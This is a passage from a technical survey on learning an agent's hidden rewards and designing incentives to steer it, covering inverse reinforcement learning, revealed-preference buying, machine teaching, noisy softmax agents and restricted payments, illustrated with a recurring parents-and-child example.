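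Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the largest regret falls to zero, the average of the reward functions that are still possible gives an optimal policy in every environment in the set. The proof doesn't establish how many rounds this takes.

The principal could move obstacles in a small maze with three goals and patches of lava, and it saw the agent run each layout twice. After three layouts, it had located all three goals and nearly all the lava. Repeating one layout revealed only the nearest goal. Random layouts also missed goals, and some had no route to any goal.

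The larger tests used a maze with continuous movement and three simulated robots, the Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. For these tests, Kleine Buening and colleagues replaced the full set of probabilities with one reward estimate from each environment seen so far. Every method received 50 demonstrations. Methods that used several environments chose 5 of 20 variants, or 10 of 20 for the maze. The researchers then trained new policies on the learned rewards in 10 other variants and scored them on a scale where 0 matched random behaviour and 100 matched the expert.

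| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments with the highest regret | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| One environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Directly copying the expert's actions | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Using several environments clearly improved results for the three robots, but the evidence for choosing those environments by regret is more mixed. Choosing by regret helped in the maze and probably with the Swimmer, while random choice scored slightly higher for the Hopper and HalfCheetah, by less than the uncertainty in the results. On the 20 variants from which the principal could choose, the regret rule was ahead or level in all four tasks, which is consistent with its being designed to do well on that set. Learning a reward function was hardly necessary for the Swimmer, since plain imitation beat every method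 that learned one.

More data from a single environment did not make up for the lack of variety. In the maze, the method that used one environment improved little as the number of demonstrations grew, while the regret rule rose to about 65% of the expert's level after 25 demonstrations and then levelled off. But the regret rule takes much more computing, because the number of policies the principal has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

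### Learning from what a buyer buys

Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which the agent is a buyer and the principal learns from purchases. The buyer has a fixed budget and can buy up to one unit of each of d goods. If the buyer's utility is linear, each unit of good j is worth a fixed amount aⱼ. When good j has price pⱼ, the buyer buys goods in decreasing order of aⱼ/pⱼ until the money runs out.

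Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, consider an observer who cannot control prices. If a buyer takes more of good i than of good j, then aᵢ/aⱼ must be at least pᵢ/pⱼ. The observer keeps an upper and a lower limit on this ratio for every pair of goods, and needs O(d² ln(d²/ε)/ε) observations to predict later purchases with an error rate of ε. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, reduced this to roughly d/ε and proved that no method can do much better when prices are drawn randomly.

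Choosing the prices and budgets helps more. Balcan and colleagues show that a questioner who sets both can find the utility function exactly in O(nd) purchases, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of goods and each value has at most n binary digits. For 16 goods and an error rate ε of 1%, leaving out constant factors, Zadimoghaddam and Roth's formula gives about 260,000 observations and d/ε gives 1,600. If each value has 11 binary digits, nd is 176. The questioner also learns the values, while observers learn only to predict purchases at prices like those they have already seen.

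The number of goods is a factor in this bound, just as the number of states is a factor in the centroid bound, and there is again a gap between the bound and the counting estimate. A buyer choosing among 16 goods takes some in full, at most one in part and none of the rest, which allows about half a million different purchases. By that count, about ten purchases could be enough to tell the utility functions apart.

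With other kinds of preferences, one purchase reveals far more. Someone who always uses two eggs per cup of flour buys them in that proportion at any price, so a single purchase reveals the proportion. Balcan and colleagues find that for such preferences, the number of purchases needed does not grow with the number of goods or digits. The counting argument gives no lower bound here because the buyer responds with exact quantities instead of picking from a finite list of actions.

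A seller may care more about profit than about the buyer's tastes. *Online Learning and Profit Maximization from Revealed Preferences* (2014) and *Watch and Learn* (Roth, Ullman and Wu, 2015) both study sellers who set prices and see what the buyer buys. Like a principal with a target policy, these sellers can stop learning about the buyer once they have found good prices. *Watch and Learn* gives methods that are efficient in both computation and the number of price changes, and applies the same approach to setting road tolls when the planner does not know how traffic slows each road.

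### A teacher who already knows the answer

In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the reward function picks examples from which a learner can work it out. The teacher never needs more examples than a questioner who doesn't know the reward function, because the teacher can predict every response and show the learner the same environments or offers the questioner would have used. The size of the smallest teaching set is therefore a lower bound on the number of rounds a questioner needs.

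The minimum number of rounds can be very low. Parents who knew only that the child's gap between park and home was between 0 and 4 needed four offers to find it to within 0.25. Someone who knew that the gap was 2 could show them a refusal at 1.875 and an acceptance at 2.125. Two such examples are enough at any precision, while the parents, who don't know the gap, need another offer each time they want to halve the range.

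In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) extend teaching to many environments. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance to a goal or contact with lava, so each piece of feedback constrains the weights with a linear inequality. They prove that if one environment cannot show some difference between features that another can, even unlimited feedback in the first leaves wrong weights possible, some of which feedback in the second would rule out.

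Their method first lists every inequality that feedback in the training environments could supply. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most new inequalities, until the chosen environments cover the list. Within those environments, it picks demonstrations or other feedback in the same way.

The researchers generated 50 layouts of a six-by-six grid and 50 of a lava maze, and held back 10 of each for testing. When teaching with demonstrations, the teacher used an average of 4.3 grid layouts and 5.5 lava layouts. Policies trained on the resulting rewards were optimal in the unseen grids and nearly optimal in the unseen lava mazes. A teacher that drew the same amount of feedback at random used slightly more layouts, 5.2 and 7.1, but covered only a small fraction of the inequalities and did worse in the unseen layouts. Since the first teacher did better with fewer layouts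 and the same amount of feedback, its advantage came from which layouts and demonstrations it picked.

The true minimum could be lower than these counts, because greedy selection does not always find the smallest set, and Larian and colleagues require the teacher to cover every inequality, including any that follow from the others. A teacher who wanted only good behaviour in new layouts might need fewer environments. Still, even a teacher who knew the reward function used several environments, which suggests that a principal who does not know it should expect to need several too.

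### Bounds on the number of rounds

In the table, d is the number of unknown rewards, k is the number of actions, ε is the allowed error and p is the allowed chance of failure. As before, b is about 1.58, and δ is the precision that follows from the principal's safety margin. The bounds count different things, so a smaller bound does not always mean a better method.

| Method or result | Goal | Main assumptions | Rounds |
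|---|---|---|---|
| Counting argument | Find every reward to within δ | The principal sees the whole policy | At least log(Rmax/δ)/log k |
| Zhang and Parkes, any guesses | Induce a target policy | Payments within a budget; a perfect planner | At most ⌈2Rmax/δ⌉^d |
| Zhang and Parkes, centroid guesses | Induce a target policy | The same, with an exact centroid | At most d log_b(Rmax/δ) |
| Amin and Singh, free choice | Find the rewards, except for scale and a constant | Any transition probabilities; the whole policy visible | O(log(d/ε)) |
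| Amin and Singh, greedy choice | Come within ε of the volume that n ideal experiments rule out | A limited set of environments; starting volume V | n ln(V/ε) |
| Amin and colleagues, chosen tasks | Find the rewards, except for a constant | Any environment and any known rewards | O(log(1/ε)) |
| Amin and colleagues, fixed environment | Find the rewards, with an error that depends on the environment | Any known rewards; policies that differ in every direction | O(d² log(d/ε)) |
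| Amin and colleagues, imposed tasks | Act within ε of the best policy | The person notices and corrects every mistake | O(d² log(d/ε)) mistakes; at least Ω(d log(1/ε)) in the worst case |
| Amin and colleagues, single runs | Take actions within ε of the best | The person takes over where the mistake happened | About (d²/ε²) log(d/(pε)) mistakes |
| Zadimoghaddam and Roth | Predict purchases | Linear utility; random prices | O(d² ln(d²/ε)/ε) |
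| Balcan and colleagues, random prices | Predict purchases | Linear utility | About d/ε |
| Balcan and colleagues, chosen prices | Find the utility function exactly | Linear utility; values with n binary digits; chosen budgets | O(nd), ignoring logarithms |

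## What if only actions are observed?

Most of the methods so far require the principal to see the agent's whole policy. In practice, parents see only which way their child walked, and a shop sees only what a customer bought. The principal doesn't need to see the actions that the agent never had to take, but missing part of the route that the agent did take can turn an easy computation into a search through millions of possibilities.

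### Missing part of the policy

To fill in a state's row of the matrix P_π in the IRL constraints, the principal must know the agent's action in that state. If it has not seen the agent's action in u states, the agent could be following any of |A|ᵘ policies. Each policy gives a polytope of reward functions, and the consistent set is the union of these polytopes. With 5 actions and 10 unseen states, there are about 9.8 million polytopes.

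Such a union need not be convex. Suppose the street from school forks. The right fork leads to the park, and the left fork leads to a corner where the child can go on to the library or home. All three places are equally far from school. If the parents see him turn left but not what he does at the corner, they learn that he values the library or home at least as much as the park. Rewards of 3, 4 and 0 for the park, library and home fit this, and so do 3, 0 and 4. Their average, 3, 2 and 2, does not fit, because a child with those rewards would have turned right. Without convexity, the centroid rule loses its guarantee, as it did when the principal would accept any of several behaviours. The principal can still search the set with a mixed integer program that has a 0-or-1 variable for each action the agent might have taken out of sight, but the time this takes can grow exponentially with the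 number of unseen states.

Now suppose that he turns right and the parents watch him all the way to the park. They still don't know what he would have done at the left-hand corner, but either way the park must be worth at least as much to him as the library, and at least as much as home. These are two linear inequalities, so the consistent set is convex.

The same is true whenever the principal sees the agent's action in every state that the agent's policy can reach from the start. The value of the observed behaviour is then a known linear expression in the rewards, and it must be at least as high as the value of every other policy. There are too many other policies to list, but the principal can treat the value V(s) of each state as a second unknown and require

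V(s) ≥ R(s) + γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′) for every state s and action a,

with equality for the actions it saw. The inequalities make V(s) at least as large as the best the agent could do from s, and the equalities make it exactly what the agent gets on the observed route. Both can hold only if the route is optimal. For 16 states and 5 actions, this gives 80 conditions on 32 unknowns, which is an easy linear program.

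The consistent set is therefore still convex, but larger, because the principal doesn't see what the agent would do off its route. A principal that sees only the child's walk to the park doesn't learn whether the child prefers the library to home, as it would from the whole policy. So it may need more rounds. The worst-case bound for centroid guesses still holds if the target is also a route, because the bound counts only one flat cut for each failed offer.

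When moves have random outcomes, a single run usually misses some states that the policy could reach. Zhang and Parkes suggest that the principal could then use Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories, which treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as being indoors or close to home. The principal averages the discounted features over the observed runs, then looks for weights under which the agent's policy scores at least as well as other policies. These averages contain sampling error, and reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many runs. Zhang and colleagues later extended policy teaching to partial observations and to partial target policies, which prescribe actions in only some states.

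### One choice with a payment on every option

If the agent makes only a single choice, there are no unseen states, because the choice is the whole policy. Dogan, Shen and Aswani study this case in *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards*. With n actions, expected rewards r₁ to rₙ and an incentive Δₐ on each action a, an agent that picks action i reveals that

rᵢ + Δᵢ ≥ rₐ + Δₐ for every other action a.

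Each pick therefore gives n − 1 inequalities on the differences between rewards. In the running example, suppose the parents offer 1.2 at the library and 1.5 at home. The totals are 3 for the park, 3.2 for the library and 2.5 for home, so the child goes to the library. The parents learn that he prefers the park to the library by at most 1.2, and the library to home by at least 0.3. Because the choices depend only on differences, Dogan and colleagues fix the first reward at 0. They estimate the others by using a linear program to find any values that satisfy all the inequalities so far.

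To keep the estimate improving, the principal sometimes draws every incentive at random from the permitted range. Dogan and colleagues prove that a random offer contradicts a guess with an error of β with probability at least αβ², where α is a constant that depends on the problem. After N random offers, the probability that the estimate is still wrong by more than β is at most

(D/β)ⁿ · e^(−α(N−1)β²),

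where D is twice the range of possible rewards.

Random offers are a slow way to learn. Suppose the parents guess that the child prefers the park to home by 2.5, when the true gap is 2. If they draw the offers for both places at random between 0 and 4, and the library plays no part, they discover the mistake only when the offer at home exceeds the offer at the park by between 2 and 2.5. This happens about 5% of the time, whereas a single offer of 2.25 at home would expose the mistake. The guaranteed learning rate also falls exponentially with the number of actions, because the proof counts only the rounds in which the offers on all the other actions are too low to matter. If each of eight other actions meets that condition one time in ten, only one round in 100 million counts. The actual learning rate may be much higher.

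In the remaining rounds, the principal uses what it has learned to work out which action would bring it the most after payment. It offers the smallest incentive it estimates would induce that action, plus a safety margin of 2βₜ, and offers nothing for the others. Dogan and colleagues measure the result by regret, the total amount by which the principal falls short of one that knew all the rewards from the start. They give a bound of O(√(T log T)) for T rounds, which would mean the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

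This bound is hard to reconcile with the algorithm as described. The principal makes a random offer in round t with probability m/t, where m is at least 4. With m = 4, it makes only about 25 random offers in 2,100 rounds. The safety margin depends on the number of random offers, and with 25 it is six times as large as it would be if all 2,100 rounds counted. The formula for the bound appears to use the smaller margin. If the principal added the larger margin to nearly every payment, its regret would grow faster than √T. The √T rate itself is not in doubt, because later work reaches it in a simpler way.

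Dogan and colleagues simulate a health provider that pays a patient to take statins. Each week, the patient chooses one of four levels of adherence, with midpoints at 5%, 25%, 60% and 90% of doses. The patient's benefit is proportional to the share of doses taken, while the burden is proportional to the square of that share. If both were multiplied by $100, for example, the four levels would be worth $4.75, $18.75, $24 and $9 a week. The patient would choose the third level, and the provider would have to pay just over $15 a week for the fourth. The provider's costs come from a large cohort study, and the simulation compares the learned incentives with those of a provider that knows every reward. It runs for 2,100 weeks, from the patient's 40th birthday to about the 80th. The simulated patient never makes a mistake and has preferences that never change, so the simulation tests the algorithm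 but not whether real patients behave as it assumes.

### Searching for one price at a time

*Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) replaces the random offers with binary search. The principal offers a payment for one action only, and each response halves the range of possible gaps between the agent's reward for its favourite action and its reward for the paid one. If the agent's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the game lasts T rounds, the principal needs about log₂ T rounds for each action. It then adds 1/T to its upper limit on the gap to avoid ties. The resulting payment is at most 2/T too high, so the principal overpays by at most 2 over the whole game.

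In this model, the principal also doesn't know its own average reward θₐ from each action, and it sees only noisy samples. This is a bandit problem, like that of a gambler trying to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Once the principal has a price for every action, it can get the agent to take whichever one it likes, so it can use any standard bandit algorithm, with its reward minus the price as the payout. One such algorithm, UCB, always picks the option with the highest average payout so far plus an allowance for uncertainty, which shrinks as the option gets more trials.

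With K actions, the search for prices adds regret in proportion to K log T, while UCB adds up to about √(KT log T). Learning the agent's hidden preferences is therefore the easier part of the problem. For the four levels of statin adherence, the search would take 48 of the 2,100 weeks. Liu and Ratliff (2024) point out in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* that even a principal that knew the optimal incentives would face an ordinary bandit problem, for which the worst-case regret of any method grows at least in proportion to √(KT).

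These formulas are more informative for long games than for short ones. The main UCB term in Scheid and colleagues' bound is 8√(KT log T), or about 2,030 for four actions and 2,100 rounds. That is nearly 1 per round, while the agent's own rewards differ by at most 1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Over a million rounds, the term averages about 0.06 per round.

The principal ends up choosing the action with the highest combined reward for both parties, because its net reward from action a is θₐ minus the agent's gap, or θₐ + rₐ minus a constant. If the parents value home at 5, the library at 3.5 and the park at 0, adding the child's rewards gives totals of 6, 5.5 and 3. The parents should pay 2 for home, which leaves them 3, because paying 1 for the library leaves them only 2.5.

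Searching for one price at a time is not the fastest method. For 10 actions and a precision of 1/1000, binary search takes about 100 rounds. The agent has 10 possible responses in each round, so the earlier counting argument gives a minimum of about 27 rounds. To get close to that, a principal would have to put payments on several actions at once. But the search adds so little to the total regret that a faster one would hardly help in a long game.

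Scheid and colleagues also study a contextual version, in which d known features describe each action and the available actions change from round to round. Both parties' rewards are weighted sums of the features. The regret is O(d√T log T), which doesn't depend on the number of actions and is within logarithmic factors of the best possible. A website could use this version to set discounts on thousands of products without searching for a separate price for each.

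All these methods rely on the agent having one fixed set of rewards. In *Learning to Lead*, what the agent wants also depends on a private type that varies randomly from round to round. Even with fixed rewards, a single arbitrary choice can make a binary search keep the wrong half of the range and never return to the right one. Liu and Ratliff therefore repeat the search, test the resulting incentives and use medians to decide which actions to keep. They allow the agent to take an arbitrary action with a probability that shrinks roughly like √(log t/t), which is about 3% in round 10,000 if the constant in front is 1. Agents that are still learning their own rewards are harder to steer, but for an agent that knows its rewards and sometimes acts arbitrarily in this way, the regret grows like √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. Dogan and colleagues had earlier proved a rate of T^(11/12) for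 such an agent. Over a million rounds, the factor that depends on T is about 1,000 in the newer result and 316,000 in the earlier one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Agents that choose with some randomness

Arbitrary choices that become rarer are a mild kind of noise, but a softmax agent, the kind of noisy agent described earlier, never stops making random choices. For a single choice, it picks option a with a probability proportional to exp((rₐ + Δₐ)/λ), where λ is the noise level. With λ = 1 and rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the child goes to the park on about 67% of days, to the library on 24% and home on 9%.

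One choice by an agent like this no longer proves an inequality about its rewards. If the parents offer 2.5 at home, the child goes home on only 55% of days, although a perfect planner with the same rewards would always go. Parents who treated one refusal as proof would conclude that he prefers the park by at least 2.5 and would permanently rule out the true gap.

What the principal gets instead is a likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour for each candidate reward function. For a path through states s₀, s₁ and so on, with actions a₀, a₁ and so on, it is

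L(R) = π(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · …,

where π is the softmax policy for R + Δ. The probabilities of the transitions belong in the product too, but they don't depend on R, so the principal can leave them out. It multiplies the likelihoods of all the paths it has seen, each with the incentive in force at the time, and looks for the reward function with the highest product.

If the agent plans noisily, a principal that knows λ can estimate how strong a preference is without offering incentives, though not with certainty. It could not do this with a perfect planner. For example, if the noisy child goes to the park on 67 of 100 days and home on 9, the parents can estimate the difference in reward between the two as λ · log(67/9), which is about 2 if λ is 1.

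If the parents don't know λ, a payment can reveal it. Doubling the rewards and the noise level together doesn't change the unpaid choices, but the payment doesn't double with them, so it separates the two cases, as these percentages show:

| Child | Offer at home | Park | Library | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards 3, 2, 1; λ = 1 | None | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Rewards 6, 4, 2; λ = 2 | None | 67% | 24% | 9% |
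| Rewards 3, 2, 1; λ = 1 | 2 | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| Rewards 6, 4, 2; λ = 2 | 2 | 58% | 21% | 21% |

In general, a payment of Δ at home raises the log of the ratio of home visits to park visits by Δ/λ. We can calculate λ from this increase, and then use it to find the size of the gap in the units of the payment.

Payments also make each day more informative. With no offer, the estimate of the gap after 100 days has a standard error of about 0.36, mostly because visits home are so rare. An offer of 2 makes the two places equally popular and lowers the standard error to 0.22. Without payments, the parents would need about 2.7 times as many days to reach the same standard error, but with the offer they have to pay on 42 of the 100 days.

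Even so, a precise estimate takes many more observations when the agent is noisy. Four offers narrowed a perfect planner's gap to a range of width 0.25. For the noisy child, with an offer of 2 and a known λ, a 95% confidence interval of the same width takes nearly 1,200 days. Each halving of the width takes one more offer for the perfect planner and four times as many days for the child.

Unseen actions cause problems here too. If the parents see only that the child turned left at the fork, they have to add up the probabilities of going on to the library and going on home. The likelihood can then have several peaks, one for each explanation, and a hill-climbing method may stop at the wrong one. If they see the whole of every route and each move has only one outcome, the standard softmax model for paths gives a log-likelihood that is concave in the rewards, so any peak is its highest point.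 Either way, the principal can infer the wrong rewards if it has the wrong model of how the agent's errors arise.

### Adjusting payments without learning the rewards

A principal that only wants results does not need to estimate the agent's reward function. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of methods called adaptive incentive design, for agents in an MDP whose rewards the principal does not know. These methods change the incentives directly in response to the agent's behaviour, without inferring its rewards.

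The softmax model shows how this can work. Suppose the agent picks option a with probability pₐ, and the principal's average result is ḡ. If option a brings the principal gₐ after payment, then raising the payment for a slightly changes the average result at the rate

pₐ(gₐ − ḡ)/λ − pₐ.

The first term is the gain from the agent choosing action a more often, and the second is the extra money paid for the times it would have chosen a anyway. The agent's rewards don't appear in the formula. The principal can observe the probabilities and its own results, and it can estimate λ from the agent's response to earlier payments.

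Suppose having their child home is worth 4 to the parents. With no payment, he comes home on 9% of days, and the formula gives a slope of about 0.24, so they should start paying. If they keep following the slope, they end up offering about 2.15. He then comes home on 46% of days, and they gain an average of about 0.85 a day after payment. They have found a good offer without estimating what the park is worth to him.

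This example has only one peak, but an MDP with many states may have several, and following the slope leads only to a local one. The principal also needs enough observations at each step to measure the slope, and in the end it learns only a good incentive for this environment. If the streets change, the principal has no reward function from which to predict the agent's new behaviour, so it has to start the search again.

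### Payments that tell agents apart

Wei and colleagues themselves use incentives for a different purpose. Their principal has a list of possible agent types and wants to find out which type it is facing. It offers one public set of payments, which is the same for every type, and chooses the payments to make the types behave as differently as possible.

In the simpler of their two cases, the principal sees the agent's whole path, and there are two types with different rewards. Each type chooses paths with probability

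P(ρ) = ζ(ρ) · exp(G(ρ)/λ)/Z,

where G(ρ) is the discounted reward along the path ρ, payments included, ζ(ρ) is the probability of the path for an agent that acts by a fixed reference policy, such as choosing at random, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula suits environments in which each action has one outcome. Where chance decides some moves, it would also make lucky outcomes more frequent than the environment allows.

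The principal maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two types' path distributions, minus a penalty for the cost of the payments. The divergence is the average of log(P₁(ρ)/P₂(ρ)) over paths taken by the first type. It measures how much evidence one such path gives, on average, that the agent is the first type rather than the second.

Suppose the parents know that their child's rewards for the park, library and home are either 3, 2 and 1 or 3, 1 and 2. With λ = 1 and no payments, both types of child go to the park two-thirds of the time, and the divergence is about 0.15 a day. Starting from even odds, the parents would need about 30 days to reach odds of 100 to 1. If they offer 2 at both the library and home, both types go to the park less and their choices differ more often. The divergence rises to 0.36, which cuts the time to about 13 days. Larger payments help little more,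 since even unlimited ones could not cut the time below about 10 days. If both types plan perfectly, they always go to the park when unpaid, but one visit tells them apart when the parents offer 2 at each of the other places. Closing the road to the park would have the same effect.

To find good payments in larger problems, Wei and colleagues derive the slope of the divergence. For a payment on a particular move, it is

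(1/λ²) · Cov₁(G₁ − G₂, φ) + (1/λ) · (E₂[φ] − E₁[φ]).

Here φ is the discounted number of times a path uses that move, G₁ − G₂ is the difference between what the two types get from a path, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark which type's paths are averaged. The first term is larger for moves that the first type makes on paths it likes much better than the second type does. The second term is larger for moves that the second type makes more often. At each step, the principal subtracts the slope of the cost from this slope and adjusts all the payments in the resulting direction.

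In the harder case, the principal gets only noisy signals about where the agent is, and there can be more than two types of agent. The types may also differ in their transition probabilities or discount factors. Wei and colleagues give the example of people operating a robot remotely, who all want to finish the task but differ in skill. Their method treats the type as a hidden part of the state that never changes. The principal then chooses payments to reduce the entropy of its beliefs about the type. Entropy measures uncertainty, and it is 1 bit when two types are equally likely and about 0.47 bits when one has a probability of 90%.

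Noisy signals also slow the parents down. Suppose they rely on a neighbour who names the right place 80% of the time and each wrong one 10%. With payments of 2 at the library and home, they would need about 26 days instead of 13.

Normally, the principal would have to re-solve every type's planning problem after each change in the payments. With softmax agents, a formula links each type's policy to the payments, so the principal can treat the whole task as a single optimisation problem and use ordinary gradient descent. The method finds a locally optimal set of payments, which may not be the best overall. In simulated grid worlds with random moves, Wei and colleagues report significantly more accurate and more efficient identification than without incentives. Paying nothing is a weak baseline, though, and the comparison does not measure how much choosing payments carefully improves on paying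 at random. The method also needs a complete list of types. If the child's real rewards match neither of the parents' two lists, more days of watching may only make the parents more confident in whichever wrong type fits better.

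## What if incentives can reach only some states?

A principal can rarely offer incentives for everything an agent might do. Parents can offer their child something for being at home, but they may be unable to do so at the park or the library. This restriction limits what the principal can learn about the agent's rewards. It can also make some behaviour impossible to induce, however much the principal learns.

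Suppose the parents in the running example can pay only at home. The child's rewards are still 3 at the park, 2 at the library and 1 at home. As they raise the offer from zero, he keeps going to the park until the offer passes 2, and then he comes home. They learn that he prefers the park to home by 2. But no offer sends him to the library, so they know only that it is worth no more to him than the park. He would have responded to every offer in the same way whether the library was worth 3 or −100 to him.

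### What the payments measure

The example illustrates a general rule. The derivation below does not come from the literature, but it starts from the standard fact that a policy's value is a linear function of how often the agent visits each state. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) also uses this fact.

Write m_π(s) for the expected number of visits to state s under policy π, where a visit n periods away counts as γⁿ. The agent's best value under an incentive function Δ is

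W(Δ) = max over π of Σ m_π(s) · (R(s) + Δ(s)), with the sum running over all states s.

For any one policy, this value rises linearly with the payment at a state, and the slope is the number of visits to that state. The agent picks the policy with the highest value, so W is the maximum of these lines. It is therefore convex, made up of straight segments that get steeper as the payment grows. A principal can observe the slope of W by counting the agent's visits to a paid state.

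A child who goes home spends 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 discounted period there, so W(Δ) is the largest of 3, 2 and 1 + Δ. It stays at 3 until the offer Δ reaches 2, then rises with a slope of 1. The library's line stays at 2, which is less than 3, so it has no effect on W.

Now let g(m) be the most that the agent can get from its own rewards while visiting the payable states at rates m, counting random mixes of policies. Then

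W(Δ) = max over m of [g(m) + Σ m(s)Δ(s)], with the sum running over the payable states.

The agent's own rewards affect this formula only through g. With unlimited payments on those states, the principal can learn how g changes as the visits increase, but nothing more detailed about the rewards. For the child, g is 3 with no visits home and 1 with the maximum number, and the offers reveal the difference of 2. With a limited budget, the principal learns less about g. Parents who could spend only 1.5 would see the flat part of W and learn that the difference is at least 1.5.

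A principal that sees the whole policy also learns about the agent's other choices, but only which option it prefers. When two policies visit the payable states equally often, payments add the same amount to both, so they can't change which one the agent prefers. The park and the library both involve no visits home, so the parents can learn which one the child likes better, but not by how much.

The layout of the environment also matters. Suppose the only way home leads through the library, where the child can either stay or go on. Once there, he goes on if the payment at home, Δ, exceeds 1. If the parents can see what he would do at the library, they learn the exact gap between the rewards of the library and home without paying anything at the library. At the start, a stop at the library followed by a permanent stay at home is worth 1.5 + 0.5Δ, which beats the park once Δ exceeds 3. The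 parents can use that switch to work out the park's reward too. If they saw only the route he took, they would see just the switch at 3 and learn that the library and home together are worth 3 less than twice the park, but not how much each is worth.

### When the missing part matters

If the principal will only ever pay in the same states, and nothing else about the environment changes, it loses nothing by knowing only g. Two reward functions with the same g, apart from a constant, lead to the same number of visits to the payable states under every offer it could make, except possibly at a tie. The "leader" in Wu and colleagues' main model cares only about these visits. It defends a computer network, can make certain machines look valuable to an attacker, and gains when the attacker visits one of them. How much the attacker values the other machines matters to the leader only through its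 effect on those visits.

The missing part matters when someone uses the learned reward function for another purpose. Suppose the park closes. The parents need to know whether the child prefers the library to home, and by how much. They know only that the library is worth at most 2 more than home, so the payment needed to bring him home could be anything from nothing to a little over 2. In fact it is a little over 1. They also would not know how much to offer if the park stayed open and they became able to pay at the library. The payment needed there is the gap between the park and the library, which their earlier offers did not measure.

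Unlike the shaping ambiguity, which no payment can remove in a fixed environment, this ignorance would disappear if the parents could also pay at the library.

### Adding the restriction to the search

The search described earlier, in which the principal guesses a reward function and tests an offer based on it, needs little change. Zhang and Parkes point out that their methods do not depend on one particular definition of an admissible incentive. A principal that cannot pay in some states adds one condition for each of them,

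Δ(s) = 0 for every state s that it cannot pay,

and keeps the limit on spending and the ban on punishments.

These conditions are also linear, so the consistent set and the set of reward functions worth guessing both stay convex, and the centroid bound on the number of rounds doesn't change.

The principal may finish sooner, because fewer reward functions are worth guessing, but it may finish by giving up. Suppose the parents have a budget of 1.5, can pay only at home and want a margin of 0.01. They need to guess only gaps of at most 1.49, where the gap is how much the child prefers the park to home. If they first guess 0.5, they offer 0.51, and he goes to the park. If they next guess 1.49, they offer 1.5, and he goes to the park again. The gap must then be at least 1.5, so no guesses remain, and the search stops after two rounds and reports failure.

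The report is correct, because the true gap is 2 and no admissible offer would have worked. But the parents still don't know whether they would need 1.6 or 60, so they can't tell how much more money to ask for.

### Targets that no budget can reach

More money would have solved that problem, but some targets can't be reached with any amount of money. If the parents want the child to go to the library but can pay him only at home, no payment will get him there. A small payment leaves him at the park, and a large one brings him home.

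The function g can be used to test for such cases. If the principal can't punish, a target policy is unreachable when some other policy, or a random mix of policies, visits every payable state at least as often and gives the agent more of its own reward. Any payment would add at least as much to that alternative as to the target. If no such alternative exists, some set of payments will make the target at least tie for best. The park is such an alternative to the library, since neither involves visits home. The parents could know this before making any offer, because they have already seen him choose the park.

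The same reasoning helps a principal choose in advance which states to make payable, when it has that choice. A payment at the start is useless because the child spends exactly one period there whatever he does. A payable state helps against a particular rival only if the target policy visits that state more often than the rival does. Wu and colleagues take the list of payable states as given and use a mixed integer program to decide how much of the budget, if any, to put on each.

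Wu and colleagues also give an example in which the budget is only just large enough. An agent on a grid can reach a goal worth 3 or a goal worth 2, and the leader can add an incentive on only one square, which is on the way to the lesser goal. If the leader puts its whole budget of 1 there, the two routes are worth the same to the agent, so the leader gets either everything it wanted or nothing, depending on how the agent breaks the tie. They therefore look for incentives that would still work if each one changed slightly. For example, an offer of 2.5 at home still brings the child home if he misjudges it by less than 0.5. They prove that such a solution exists whenever the leader could get its best result, assuming ties go its way, without using the whole budget.

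Requiring one exact policy can also make a principal report failure when nothing it cares about has gone wrong. When Wu and colleagues remove an obstacle from the grid, each goal has two equally good routes. The only square where the principal can offer a payment lies on both routes to the lesser goal, so no payment can make the agent strictly prefer one of them. A principal that required a particular route would have to report failure, even though either route would have suited it.

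Another kind of restriction arises when several agents face the same incentives. Dufton and Larson study this case for a principal that knows all of their rewards. For each state and action, it only has to keep the strictest agent's constraint, so the linear program is no larger for a thousand website visitors than for one. For two children who prefer the park to home by 2 and 3.5, a payment of 3.51 at home brings both of them back. (In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), by contrast, the leader can set separate payments for each of several independent agents, and for each action in each state.)

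If no shared incentive works for every agent, Dufton and Larson suggest looking for the largest group that one incentive can teach. Their method tries subsets of agents in order of size, and 20 agents have about a million subsets. They also suggest accepting behaviour that resembles the target. One of their measures sums the squared differences between a policy's transition probabilities and the target's, and gives the policy a score of e^(−sum). This measure is too crude for the running example. If the target is home, the sum is 2 for both the library and the park, so both score about 0.14, even if the parents would much prefer the library.

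### Altering the terrain

Paying in every state is not always enough either, as the earlier two-state case showed. *Cultivating Desired Behaviour* (Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with four cells in a square and a goal in the lower-right cell. Under the target policy, the agent takes a circular route from the lower-left cell, going up, across the top and down to the goal instead of stepping right.

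Payments on cells cannot make the agent follow the target route. The agent can always stay where it is, so it moves only if the next cell is worth more than the present one. On the target route, the lower-right cell must therefore be worth more than the upper-right, which must be worth more than the upper-left. But an agent in the lower-left cell can move directly to either the lower-right or the upper-left, so it will step right, to the cell that is worth more.

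As in the two-state case, the principal could avoid this problem by paying for actions, given enough money. The limit matters when the principal can see or reward only the state the agent ends up in.

Rabinovich and colleagues keep the rewards fixed and change where the agent's actions lead. They compare this to putting training wheels on a child's bicycle, when neither a demonstration nor a promise of sweets would help much. In the four-cell square, these changes did produce the circular route.

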